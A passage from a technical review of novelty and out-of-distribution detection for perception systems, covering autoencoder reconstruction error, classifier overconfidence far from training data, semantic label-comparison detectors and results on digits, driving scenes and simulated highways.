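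Real handwritten digits produce the same failure without any search. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a separate autoencoder on each of the ten digits and treated the other nine as novel. The autoencoder trained on 0s reconstructed some images of other digits more accurately than about half of the test 0s. A threshold low enough to catch those images would also flag about half of the test 0s as novel.

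The false-negative rates here are for the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. With the best latent-layer width for each digit, the detector missed 0.4% of novel images when the known digit was 1, 4.0% when it was 0, 72.3% when it was 3, and 99.8% when it was 8. One plausible reason is that a network trained on 1s learns little more than a straight line, while one trained on 8s learns curves in most parts of the frame, from which it can reconstruct many other digits. If so, a naive detector may get worse as its known classes become more varied, and may therefore also do badly on road scenes, which are far more varied than 8s.

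A narrower latent layer limits what the network can reconstruct, but its effect on the miss rate is irregular. When the known digit was 2, the miss rate was 47.4% with 4 latent units, 95.9% with 8 and 100% with 16 or more. When the known digit was 0, the miss rate fell from 24.0% with 2 units to 4.0% with 8, then rose to 76.4% with 128, fell to 21.7% with 256 and rose again to 96.7% with 512. Too narrow a layer also makes detection worse, because it distorts the reconstructions of known images and so raises the threshold.

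A network with a latent layer as wide as the image can copy its input unchanged. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) notes that anomaly detection would then be impossible, since every error would be zero. However, Bouman and Heskes found that two-unit networks, which are far too narrow to copy images in general, still rebuilt images unlike anything in their training data. This counts against the view of some researchers that such copying explains the whole problem.

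### Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

The confidence detector instead depends on the classifier spreading its probability over several classes when an input resembles none of them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ordinary ReLU networks fail to do this on inputs far enough from the training data.

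A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. A network of such units therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. This is also true of networks with convolutional layers and the common pooling operations.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The line can enter each region only once, because the regions are convex: a line that left one and came back would have to pass through points that belong to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the score of class k is

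f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k,

where s_k is the rate at which that score grows along the line and a_k is a constant. Unless two classes tie exactly for the largest rate, one class pulls away from the others. Writing m for that class, its softmax probability is

p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(s_m − s_k) + a_k − a_m)),

with the sum over all the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so p_m approaches 1. With two classes, equal constants and a difference of 0.2 between the rates, the probability is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

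The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which is almost certain in a normally trained network, and it covers nearly every direction. Some obvious repairs also fail. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, as the ODIN detector does, slows the confidence's approach to 1 but does not stop it. Raising the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.9999 only increases the distance at which an input exceeds it.

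Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do not have this problem. Each score in such a network is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. An input far from all of them gets scores close to zero, so the classes receive nearly equal probabilities.

#### Images with a limited pixel range

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image therefore cannot be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise notes that a bounded range rules out arbitrarily high confidence. That is correct, but a detector based on confidence can still miss a novel input if the classifier assigns it a confidence of 0.99.

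Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident in some class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was only 1.5. After they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. For networks trained on colour photographs, the median factors were larger, from 8.1 to 28.1, but the networks remained overconfident on at least 99.8% of the images.

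The result was milder for ordinary novel images. The table shows how the digit classifier, trained on all ten digits, responded to several kinds of input at a threshold that accepts 95% of digits.

| Novel input | Average highest probability | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 37.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.654 | 12.1% |
| Greyscale photographs | 0.492 | 0.3% |
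| Smoothed random noise | 0.463 | 0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise the confidence | 1.000 | 100% |

In the first four rows, the classifier is less confident on images that look less like digits, as a confidence detector needs it to be. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not predict high confidence on any particular strange image. The theorem shows only that nothing in the architecture keeps confidence low away from the data. As a result, changing each noise pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to defeat the detector completely in the last row.

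Rausch and colleagues missed 69% of letters, compared with 37.4% in the table, while raising slightly fewer false alarms. They used printed fonts and a different network, so this is not a controlled comparison. Heavy print may contribute to the gap because it has more bright pixels than a pen stroke, and brighter input can widen the differences between the scores, as multiplying by α does. Darkening the letters step by step and tracking the probabilities would test this.

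### Repairs to the two scores

For autoencoders, one repair is to measure how unusual the compressed code is as well as how accurately the decoder rebuilds the image. Denouden and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a code lies from the average training code in units of the training codes' own spread. For a code z, with average μ and covariance matrix Σ,

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

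The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training codes vary little. The novelty score is the sum of this distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on a separate set of known images so that neither dominates.

In the four-pixel example, the double bar has the code (1, 1), whereas the training codes are (b, 0) and (0, b). If the two classes are equally common and b is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the two numbers in a training code add up to 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The double bar's numbers add up to 2, about 19 standard deviations above that average, so the detector flags it despite its zero reconstruction error. But a faint double bar with brightness 0.45 has the code (0.45, 0.45), which is exactly the average of the training codes. Its distance and error are both zero, so the detector misses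 it. A single average works poorly when the known classes form separate groups. Denouden and colleagues tested only one known digit at a time and left the extension to several classes for later work.

In their tests, the combined score lowered the false-negative rate for eight of the ten digits, at the latent widths where reconstruction error worked best. The rate fell from 99.8% to 62.5% for the digit 8 and from 72.3% to 41.3% for 3, but rose from 27.2% to 65.6% for 5. Bouman and Heskes are generally sceptical of distances in the latent layer, because novel images can also receive codes close to those of known ones.

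Other fixes change how the autoencoder is trained. Bouman and Heskes mention a memory module that restricts reconstruction to stored normal patterns, though it makes the network much worse at rebuilding known images. They also point to Yoon and colleagues, who treat the reconstruction error as an energy, where lower energy means higher probability. Because the probabilities of all possible inputs must add up to one, making the training images more probable makes other inputs less probable. Training therefore raises the error wherever the network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs too well, which ordinary training does not do.

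For classifiers, the energy score uses information that the softmax discards. With class scores z₁ to z_K, it is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

and a detector flags inputs with high energy. Recall the two sets of seven digit scores that gave the same top probability: 8 against six 1s, and −2 against six −9s. Their energies are about −8 and 2. The second image matches every class badly, and its energy reveals this although its probability does not. The energy score is still a function of the same class scores, however. If the leading score grows without limit along one of the lines in the theorem, the energy keeps falling and the input looks ever more familiar.

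Hein and colleagues retrained the classifier, filling half of each training batch with noise images and penalising the network for any confidence on them. In a stronger version, the training procedure altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then applied the penalty to the altered image. With this version, the error rate on the digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. The detector's miss rate fell from 100% to 4.2% on the altered noise and from 12.1% to 0.3% on pictures of clothing. On handwritten letters it fell only from 37.4% to 31.3%, and they observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the novel images are similar in structure to the known ones.

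## Detectors based on the meaning of the input

The naive detector compares pixels, and by that measure most of the withheld digits resemble known ones. In 2021 Rausch and colleagues proposed two changes to make detection depend more on which symbol an image shows. Their semi-semantic detector still compares pixels, but the number of known classes determines the size and depth of its autoencoder. Their fully semantic detector keeps that autoencoder but, instead of comparing pixels, flags an input when the classifier labels the original and the rebuilt image differently.

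### Three rules for the autoencoder's layers

The rule for latent width limits the number of units f in the latent layer. For n known classes,

⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ f ≤ n,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The lower limit is the number of binary digits needed to give every class its own code, and the upper limit allows one unit per class. Rausch and colleagues reason that a layer of this size forces the autoencoder to encode the known classes. An image of any other class should then come back with a clear error.

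The rule for depth limits the total number of layers l, including input and output:

2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 ≤ l ≤ 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3.

It starts with ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers each for the encoder and decoder, adds the input and output layers, and allows one layer more or fewer. The total, l, must be odd because the network needs a single middle layer.

The rule for layer widths covers the remaining hidden layers. Let N be the number of pixels and L = ⌈log₂ N⌉. Number the hidden layers from the input inwards as j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and do the same from the output. With the original sums worked out, the width h of layer j has to satisfy

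2^(L − 2^(j+1) + 1) ≤ h ≤ 2^(L − j(j+1)/2).

The layers therefore shrink quickly towards the middle and then widen again. This is meant to make the network abstract from pixels to classes within a few layers.

For seven digits and 784 pixels, log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8, which rounds up to 3, and log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6, which rounds up to 10.

| Part of the network | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
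| Latent units | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Layers (odd numbers only) | 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 | 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 | 7 |
| Units in each outer hidden layer | 2⁹ = 512 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 512 |
| Units in each layer of the next pair | 2⁷ = 128 | 2⁹ = 512 | 128 |

A nine-layer network would have another pair of layers with 8 to 128 units each. The rules allow almost a million symmetrical seven-layer networks (5 × 513 × 385), so Rausch and colleagues found the best one, 784-512-128-7-128-512-784, by experiment.

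Both hidden widths of the best network are at their lower limits, so a network just outside the limits might have been better. The researchers tried networks outside the limits and report in the journal version of their paper that none beat those inside.

The width rule also stops working as the number of classes grows. With 33 to 64 classes of digit-sized images, the network needs at least 13 layers and the latent layer needs at least six units, but the layers next to it may have at most 2⁰ = 1 unit each. For 100 classes of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, that limit is one eighth of a unit. Applying the rules to a larger problem would require changing the formula.

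### Whether a narrow layer has to hold the class

The argument for the latent width treats each unit as a binary digit, but a unit outputs a real number. One unit could in principle separate seven classes by taking seven different values, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ is not a strict minimum. A narrow layer also doesn't have to encode the class. The autoencoder is trained without labels, only to minimize pixel error, so its seven latent values may partly describe the slant of the digit or the thickness of the stroke if that reduces the error more than encoding the class does.

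The rule for latent width allows one or two units for two known digits and two or three units for three. The two-unit autoencoders that Bouman and Heskes trained on two or three digits satisfy this rule, so they are a useful test. The network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s separated the 4s from the 5s in its latent layer, with the 7s between them, but it too could rebuild an unfamiliar shape almost perfectly. A narrow latent layer that sorts the known classes fairly well therefore does not guarantee that every unfamiliar image will be distorted when the network rebuilds it.

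Other work supports the general direction of the rule, but not its formula. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) recommends compressing the latent space as far as possible while the network can still rebuild known data well. It argues that unusual inputs then fall outside what the latent space can represent. This criterion depends on measuring how well the network rebuilds known data, not on the number of classes.

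*Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023) compares autoencoders with latent layers of 1 to 128 units for finding defects in a process that builds parts from strips of composite material. With 128 units, the autoencoder rebuilt normal and defective samples equally well, so the reconstruction error could not be used to distinguish them. With two units, it rebuilt both poorly. The researchers found the useful width between these extremes by testing.

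*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) argues against requiring a narrow layer, noting that most papers justify it by analogy and never test a network without one. It studies autoencoders with wide latent layers and with skip connections, which carry information around the middle of the network. On one-dimensional toy data, Bayesian autoencoders with infinitely wide layers gave errors that resembled a reasonable estimate of where the data were dense. This weakens the claim that a wide network must copy everything, but one-dimensional data are much simpler than images.

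*ARAE* instead changes how the network learns. According to the paper, autoencoders copy anomalies because they learn low-level, generic features of the input. Its training procedure therefore makes the latent layer more stable against small adversarial changes, which should make the learned features more meaningful. This changes which features the latent layer holds, whereas the rules for layer sizes only limit how much it can hold.

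### Results of the semi-semantic detector

Rausch and colleagues first narrowed the naive detector's latent layer from 50 units to seven and left the rest unchanged. They then applied all three rules. The table gives the preprint's counts per 100 images in each group.

| Detector | Autoencoder | Known digits flagged | Withheld digits missed | Letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 784-50-50-50-784 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
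| Narrow latent layer only | 784-50-7-50-784 | 2 | 57 | 0 |
| Semi-semantic, all three rules | 784-512-128-7-128-512-784 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

(In the second row, the preprint lists 57 withheld digits as missed and 42 as caught, so one image is unaccounted for.)

Narrowing the latent layer helped, but the detector still missed far more withheld digits than the confidence detector, which missed 14. Most of the improvement came with the other two rules. With the full set of rules, the detector missed fewer novel inputs of both kinds than the confidence detector, but raised five more false alarms.

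The network's shape may not have been responsible. The version with only a narrow latent layer has about 80,000 parameters, while the one that follows all three rules has about 938,000. A larger network can rebuild known digits more accurately. That lowers the threshold, which may reveal more novel digits whether or not the layers shrink in the prescribed way. A 784-590-7-590-784 network has nearly as many parameters as the larger version but breaks the rule for depth, so testing it would help separate the effect of size from that of the rules.

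If the threshold was again the 99th percentile of the training errors and the true false-alarm rate was therefore 1%, a test would produce eight or more false alarms, as this one did, in only about one of 120,000 cases. The large network probably overfitted its training images, which makes a threshold based on them too low. Part of the drop in misses would then come from a stricter threshold rather than a better score. The researchers could have compared the detectors more fairly by using their 12,500 other images of known digits to set the threshold for a real false-alarm rate of 1%.

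The choice of network may also have made the result look better. Rausch and colleagues describe one set of 100 withheld digits and no separate set for choosing among networks. If they picked the network that did best on those same images, its count of eight is probably too favourable. For example, if 20 networks each had a true miss rate of 12% and their errors were independent, the one with the fewest misses would be expected to miss only about six images in 100.

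In the journal version, which Rausch and colleagues published in *Applied Sciences* in October 2021, the miss rate on withheld digits falls from 84% with the naive detector to 4% with the semi-semantic one. In the preprint, it falls from 83% to 8%. Both versions use the same rules and the same chosen network. With only 100 images, 4 and 8 misses are compatible with the same underlying rate, so a retrained network or a new draw of images could explain the difference.

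The only check on the work was by Yunsu Cho, who had recently joined the group and reproduced all the experiments from a nearly final version of the paper. This makes a simple mistake less likely, but it doesn't show how the rules perform elsewhere. According to the preprint, nobody had yet evaluated the rules extensively, and in the journal version the evidence for them is limited to the handwritten digits.

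### Comparing two labels

Even with the new layers, the pixel errors of known and withheld digits overlapped. Rausch and colleagues concluded that the pixel error itself was part of the problem, because it does not account for meaning.

The fully semantic detector uses the semi-semantic autoencoder and the classifier from the confidence detector. It has four steps.

1. Classify the input image x and record the label c(x).
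2. Pass x through the autoencoder to obtain the rebuilt image r(x).
3. Classify r(x) with an identical copy of the classifier and record the label c(r(x)).
4. Flag x as novel if the two labels differ, and otherwise pass it.

The detector flagged all 100 withheld digits and all 100 letters. It also wrongly flagged 20 of the 100 known digits, compared with eight for the semi-semantic detector. Rausch and colleagues accept the additional false alarms because they regard them as less critical than misses.

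On a vehicle, the copy of the classifier would be a second instance of the perception software, running on rebuilt sensor data. Its output could be a list of objects instead of one label. Two lists can differ in one distant object or in every object, so a designer would also need a rule for how much they may differ before the detector flags the input.

The researchers write that they cannot generalise the rules or the architecture from their samples and experiments, and that digits and letters differ from the data a vehicle receives. They call for tests on real traffic images and with other types of network.

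#### A letter that is caught and a digit that is missed

Suppose the classifier labels a printed A as a 4 with a probability of 0.995. The confidence detector would accept it. The autoencoder has learned only digits, and its encoder may give the A a code close to those of the 9s, so the decoder returns an image like a 9. The classifier labels this rebuilt image as a 9, and a detector that compares the two labels flags the A because they differ.

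If the classifier labels a withheld 3 as an 8, also with a probability of 0.995, the outcome depends on how the autoencoder reconstructs the image.

| Rebuilt image | Its label | Label comparison | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate copy of the 3 | 8 | missed | small |
| An 8 | 8 | missed | larger |
| A 9 | 9 | caught | larger |

If the copy is accurate, the classifier makes the same mistake on it as on the original, because the two images are nearly identical. The autoencoder could also turn the 3 into an 8, which repeats the classifier's mistake. This is quite plausible, since both networks learned from images of the same seven digits and an 8 is one of the closest matches to a 3.

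A pixel threshold might still catch the 3 that the autoencoder reconstructs as an 8, because the new strokes on the left side of the digit change the image. If they turn 40 black pixels white, they alone add 40/784, or about 0.05, to the mean squared error. The fully semantic detector no longer checks this error, so it can miss an input that its autoencoder has visibly altered. Flagging an input when either the labels differ or the pixel error is high would close this gap, but it would also produce the false alarms of both tests.

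No such miss occurred in the experiment, but the classifier labeled 14 withheld digits with more than 0.99 probability. Each would have passed if the classifier had given its rebuilt image the same label.

### What may have caused the disagreements

In the confidence detector, an image has no label if none of its probabilities exceeds 0.99. Rausch and colleagues do not say what the fully semantic detector does when neither the original nor the rebuilt image has a probability above that limit. The classifier alone had rejected 86 of the withheld digits and 31 of the letters. Assuming the same trained classifier and test images were used, the meaning of the zero misses depends on how the fully semantic detector treats such cases.

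- The detector might flag every original without a label. The old confidence rule would then account for those 117 catches, and the comparison would have had to catch only the other 14 digits and 69 letters.
- It might treat two missing labels as agreement. Every one of the 117 rejected images would then have had to come back as something the classifier accepted with more than 0.99 probability.
- It might ignore the limit and compare the most probable classes. All 200 novel images would then have changed their most probable class when rebuilt, while 80 of the 100 known digits kept theirs.

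The first treatment requires the least from the autoencoder and seems the most natural for a safety monitor. But no experiment in the paper tests the label comparison and the confidence limit separately, so the totals cannot show which of them was responsible for the results.

Even under the first treatment, changes from one digit to another probably do not explain all the remaining catches. If each of the 83 rebuilt images received one of the seven labels at random, about one in seven would match the label of its original, giving about 12 misses. The chance of having no misses would be (6/7)⁸³, or about three in a million. Matches should be even more common in practice, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. A systematic shift could prevent matches, for instance if every A were classified as a 4 and rebuilt as a 9, but it would have to hold for nine letters in many fonts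 as well as for the digits.

A simpler hypothesis is that many of the reconstructed images were too blurred for the classifier to label. If the classifier labeled the original but not its reconstruction, the two results would differ and the detector would flag the input.

Training on squared pixel error tends to produce blur when the latent layer is narrow. Suppose two equally common images have the same latent code, and one pixel is white (1) in the first image and black (0) in the second. If the decoder gives this pixel the value v, the average error is

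((1 − v)² + v²) / 2,

which is smallest at v = 0.5. The decoder therefore does best by painting the pixel grey. The classifier learned from sharp originals, so grey strokes could easily push its highest probability below 0.99.

The false alarms fit this hypothesis. The classifier rejected only three known digits in their original form, so at least 17 of the 20 false alarms must come from the rebuilt image. The two-unit network in *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* shows that a layer can be narrow enough to distort normal inputs too, although seven units for seven digits is a milder case.

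However, blur that affected all images equally cannot fully explain the result, because the detector flagged every novel image and only a fifth of the known ones. The decoder would have to reconstruct novel images much less accurately than known ones. That could happen if the codes of novel images fall between those of the known digits and the decoder returns a blend. Bouman and Heskes found such a blend of a 0 and a 1 in one of their networks.

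A detector that worked this way could still be useful, but it would respond more to whether the rebuilt image is legible than to whether the meaning had changed. It would also be difficult to improve, because a sharper autoencoder would remove false alarms caused by blur but might also miss more of the novel digits.

The hypothesis would be easy to check. For each of the 300 test images, the researchers could record both labels and both highest probabilities, then count how many flags came from a change of digit and how many from a missing label. They could also repeat the test without the 0.99 limit. If blur caused most of the catches, many misses should return. Alternatively, they could retrain the classifier on both the original and rebuilt images of known digits. It would then tolerate the blur, and any remaining flags would more likely reflect a change of digit.

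### Comparing probabilities or features instead

*MagNet* (2017), which predates the fully semantic detector, also classifies both an image and its reconstruction, but does so to defend against adversarial attacks. Its detectors learn only from normal images. Some measure reconstruction error, and another compares the classifier's probabilities for all classes between the original and the reconstruction. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so it keeps the pixel check that the fully semantic detector drops.

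With P as the list of probabilities for the original, Q as the list for the rebuilt image, and M = (P + Q)/2 as their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Mₖ) + ½ Σ Qₖ log(Qₖ / Mₖ),

where the sums run over all classes. It is zero when the two lists are identical. Two examples with two classes show how it differs from a comparison of the most probable labels.

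| Original | Rebuilt image | Most probable class | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | changes | 0.020 |
| (0.995, 0.005) | (0.6, 0.4) | stays the same | 0.152 |

The divergence is small when a slight shift flips an uncertain answer and much larger when a confident answer becomes uncertain. It also gives a value when neither image reaches a confidence limit, which avoids the gap in the fully semantic procedure. Because the score is continuous, a designer can choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on separate normal images. Comparing labels gives only a yes or no, with no threshold for adjusting the false-alarm rate.

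The divergence almost disappears when the classifier is very confident in the same class for both images, because both lists then give that class a probability close to 1. *MagNet* addresses this by dividing the class scores by a temperature T, a number above 1, before applying the softmax. Suppose there are two classes, and the leading score is 10 points ahead for the original image and 5 points ahead for the rebuilt one. At T = 1 the highest probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.993, but at T = 5 they are clearly different, at 0.88 and 0.73. This might expose a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 both times, but less confidently the second time. It would not help if the autoencoder had copied the 3 accurately.

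Success at detecting attacks does not transfer directly to unseen classes. A 7 altered by an attacker is still a 7, so moving it back towards ordinary digits may restore the correct label and reveal the attack. A withheld 3 has no correct label among the seven training classes, so reconstruction cannot restore one. The labels before and after reconstruction differ only if the autoencoder and the classifier happen to make different errors.

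*Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) takes a different approach, for fetal ultrasound videos. A classifier first assigns the input to one of the known classes. A diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, then generates an image of that class. Comparing labels would be pointless here, because the generated image is supposed to belong to the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong. The detector instead compares the classifier's internal features for the two images. If these are the lists of numbers f and f′, the score is their cosine similarity,

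(f · f′) / (|f| |f′|),

and low similarity indicates a novel input.

Applied to the digits, this method would deliberately turn the withheld 3 into an 8 and then check whether the original image has the features of an 8. It could therefore catch a case that comparing labels misses, if the classifier's features still distinguish the two shapes.

The method depends on the first prediction, though, and the ultrasound classifier was right on only 88% of known inputs. For the other 12%, the model tries to generate an image of the wrong known class, and the features may differ enough to raise a flag. The flag is a false alarm if only unseen classes count as novel, but a correct detection if the monitor is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes.

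## Results on photographs and driving scenes

The fully semantic detector missed no novel inputs when tested on small grey images of single symbols. Street photographs vary in lighting and weather, and each shows dozens of objects, most of them familiar even when one is new. In 2023, Rausch and three colleagues in Clausthal tested a related detector on such photographs, and it could not tell novel scenes from ordinary ones. Later detectors have done better, mainly by using networks pretrained on much larger image collections.

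### GANomaly on Berkeley DeepDrive

Habib and colleagues used a detector from Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon's *GANomaly* (2018) and did not test the label comparison itself. The detector compares latent codes instead of pixels or labels, and it works in four steps.

1. An encoder G_E compresses the image x into a code z = G_E(x).
2. A decoder rebuilds an image x̂ from z.
3. A second encoder E, with weights of its own, compresses the rebuilt image into a code ẑ = E(x̂).
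4. The detector flags x if the distance |z − ẑ| exceeds a threshold.

The first encoder and the decoder together form the generator. Because the generator is trained only on normal images, it is expected to fail to restore an unfamiliar object. If it fails, the two codes will differ.

During training, a further network called the discriminator learns to tell original images from rebuilt ones. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

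L = L_adv + 20 L_con + L_enc,

where L_adv is the difference between the discriminator's internal features for the original and the rebuilt image, L_con is the absolute pixel difference between them, and L_enc is the distance between the two codes. The weight of 20 makes an accurate copy the main goal.

Habib and colleagues first ran the detector on handwritten digits, treating one digit at a time as the novel class, and roughly reproduced the original results. They then used Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of street images from different places, times of day and weather conditions. Their set had about 10,000 images labelled with 19 classes, and they counted every image with a rider, train, motorcycle or bicycle as novel. They trained the detector on 6,239 images without these classes.

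The table gives the counts for two scores. The first is the original score, the distance between G_E(x) and E(x̂). The second uses the first encoder twice and measures the distance between G_E(x) and G_E(x̂). The table's second row is calculated from the column totals and the reported precision and sensitivity of 0.50.

| | Novel scenes missed, of 957 | Normal scenes flagged, of 902 |
|---|---|---|
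| Score with a reported sensitivity of 0.98 | 954 (99.7%) | 16 (1.8%) |
| Score with a reported sensitivity of 0.50 | 448 (46.8%) | 442 (49.0%) |

Both sensitivities count "normal" as the positive class, so the 0.98 is the share of normal images accepted and doesn't show that the detector catches novel ones. It caught three novel scenes, whereas flagging 1.8% of all images at random would have caught about 17. With the other score, the detector flagged 53% of novel scenes and 49% of normal ones, a difference that could be due to chance with samples of this size.

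If the generator copies an image perfectly (x̂ = x), the score that uses one encoder twice is zero whatever the image shows. The original score becomes |G_E(x) − E(x)|, the difference between the outputs of two encoders trained to match only on normal images, so it could still be high for a novel image. The paper's text and table captions contradict each other about which score produced which set of counts, so the published figures don't establish whether the original score had this advantage.

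#### Why the generator restored the motorcycles

The generator copied novel objects well. In one example, it reproduced a motorcycle without visible distortion. Habib and colleagues attribute this to features that normal and novel classes share, such as when a train looks much like a block of buildings. A motorcycle likewise has wheels, lights and shiny metal, which the generator had learned to draw from cars. Habib and colleagues had also modified the network to rebuild complex scenes in high quality. This probably made the problem worse, because a generator that can draw any small patch of a street can draw a motorcycle without having seen one.

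The novel objects were also harder to detect because they covered far fewer pixels than the known ones. Suppose a motorcycle fills 120 by 80 pixels of a 1,280 by 720 frame, about 1% of the area, and the network rebuilds it badly, with a mean squared error of 0.05 there and 0.005 elsewhere. The error of the whole frame rises only from 0.005 to about 0.0055. The error could easily differ by more than that between a street lined with trees and a plain one. GANomaly compares codes, but a code that summarises the whole frame probably dilutes a small object in much the same way. The digit test didn't have this problem because the novel symbol filled the image.

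Some of the misses came from the data rather than the detector. Habib and colleagues found images labeled "train" in which no train is visible, and others in which the novel object is tiny or unclear. Such images inflate the miss rate, but the paper does not report how many there are. They are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the generator also copied objects that were clearly visible.

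#### The 96.3% from separate scaling

Habib and colleagues converted the raw scores s to a range from 0 to 1 with

ŝ = (s − min) / (max − min),

where the minimum and maximum came from all the images together. They chose a threshold of 0.5 after looking at the scores of the training images and of 98 novel images from the test set, about a tenth of all the novel ones. Even with this help, the detector failed.

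They then tried scaling the normal and novel images separately, using the minimum and maximum scores of each group. With a threshold of 0.47, the detector now missed 44 novel scenes (4.6%) and flagged 24 normal ones (2.7%), for an accuracy of 96.3%.

Scaling normal and novel scores separately can create a difference that isn't in the raw scores. Suppose nearly all normal and novel images have raw scores between 10 and 12, but one normal image scores 30 and one novel image scores 2. A normal image with a raw score of 11 becomes (11 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.05, and a novel image with the same raw score becomes (11 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.9. The threshold then separates two images that received identical scores from the detector.

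The miss rate of 4.6% is not evidence that GANomaly works, because on the road the system would have to determine whether an image is novel, which is the detector's job, before it could choose the formula. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that anomaly detection must work without prior knowledge of the unknown images, and they conclude that GANomaly could not classify unknown driving scenes as anomalies.

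### Vehicles on an empty highway

An easier driving task gave better results, but only in simulation. *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) trained autoencoders on images of empty roads and counted any vehicle as novel. The detector, developed at Volvo Cars and the University of Gothenburg, was meant for a "safety cage" that switches the car to a predefined safe mode.

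The study compared two scores. The first was the reconstruction error. The second was how far a new image lay outside a boundary that a one-class support vector machine had learned around the training examples, with the latent layer reduced to 512 averages. The table gives AUROC values, for which 50% is chance.

| Test images | Reconstruction error | Latent code |
|---|---|---|
| Real roads (KITTI dataset) | 61% | 47% |
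| Simple simulator (Pro-SiVIC), in colour | 98% | 95% |
| The same images in greyscale | 70–73% | 87% |
| Detailed simulator (CARLA), best network | 99% | 68% |

Mosin and colleagues began with a pilot study on real photographs. They trained an autoencoder on only 266 images of empty roads and tested it on 57 more and on 31 images with vehicles. The autoencoder reconstructed a scene with a silver car much like an empty road, and it made errors along the edges of treetops that were unrelated to vehicles. The researchers then moved to simulators to control the scenery, and the good results come only from these simulated roads. The small training set may explain part of the pilot's failure, so the pilot does not prove that the method must fail on real roads.

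The detectors succeeded partly because of colour. Most vehicles in the simple simulator were yellow, which stands out against a grey road. When the researchers repainted the yellow vehicles grey, the reconstruction score of one image fell from 0.246, the highest in the test, to 0.101, below the average for images with vehicles. Its latent-code score fell only from 0.171 to 0.166. Removing colour from all the images weakened both detectors, but it weakened the latent-code detector less.

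A few difficult images can greatly affect the false-alarm rate. To catch all 31 vehicle images in colour, the reconstruction detector had to flag 61 of the 100 empty roads. Allowing about one miss (3%) reduced the false alarms to 5%. Using the latent code caught all 31 with 13% false alarms. The 61% and 13% are shares of the empty roads, not of all flagged images as the paper states. False alarms made up 66% of the flagged images (61 of 92) for the reconstruction detector and 30% (13 of 44) for the latent code.

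#### Results that depend on the network

With the detailed simulator, the network's design mattered more than which of the two scores was used. Mosin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder with 3 million parameters and a large one with 22 million, each with and without skip connections. These are the AUROC values for the reconstruction error after 1,000 passes through the training data.

| Network | Pro-SiVIC, no skips | Pro-SiVIC, skips | CARLA, no skips | CARLA, skips |
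|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.8% | 97.6% | 92.9% | 52.5% |
| Large | 90.2% | 89.8% | 33.2% | 99.3% |

On the CARLA images, skip connections greatly improved novelty detection in the large network but severely worsened it in the small one. This pattern doesn't follow from the theory of reconstruction error. If anything, a path around the latent layer should make it easier to copy a vehicle, which would hurt detection in both networks. The researchers suggest that the connections helped the large network learn to reconstruct normal images properly.

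Some values were far below 50%, meaning the detector usually scored scenes with vehicles as more normal than empty roads. A simple autoencoder from earlier work by Stocco and colleagues scored 4.6% on CARLA, possibly because the smooth body of a car is easier to reconstruct than the scenery it hides. The reconstruction error would then measure how complicated a scene is, whether or not it contains something new.

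The 99.3% figure also benefits from selection, because it is the best result from eight combinations of network and training time, all compared on the same 98 test images. A designer who had chosen one network beforehand could have ended up with the 33.2% result. Mosin and colleagues report this variation and call for tests on real data before anyone uses the method in production cars. They add that earlier studies consistently found lower performance on real images than on simulated ones.

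### Learning what makes two images alike

Another approach is to train a network to judge whether two images show the same kind of thing. *Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning* (Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi, 2022) does this with a detector called ReSeND, which learns from pairs of photographs in ImageNet-1K. A feature extractor turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a transformer, a network that can compare several inputs with one another, processes the two lists together. The output is a similarity σ between 0 and 1. The target l is 1 if the two photographs belong to the same class and 0 otherwise, and training minimises the sum of (σ − l)² over all pairs.

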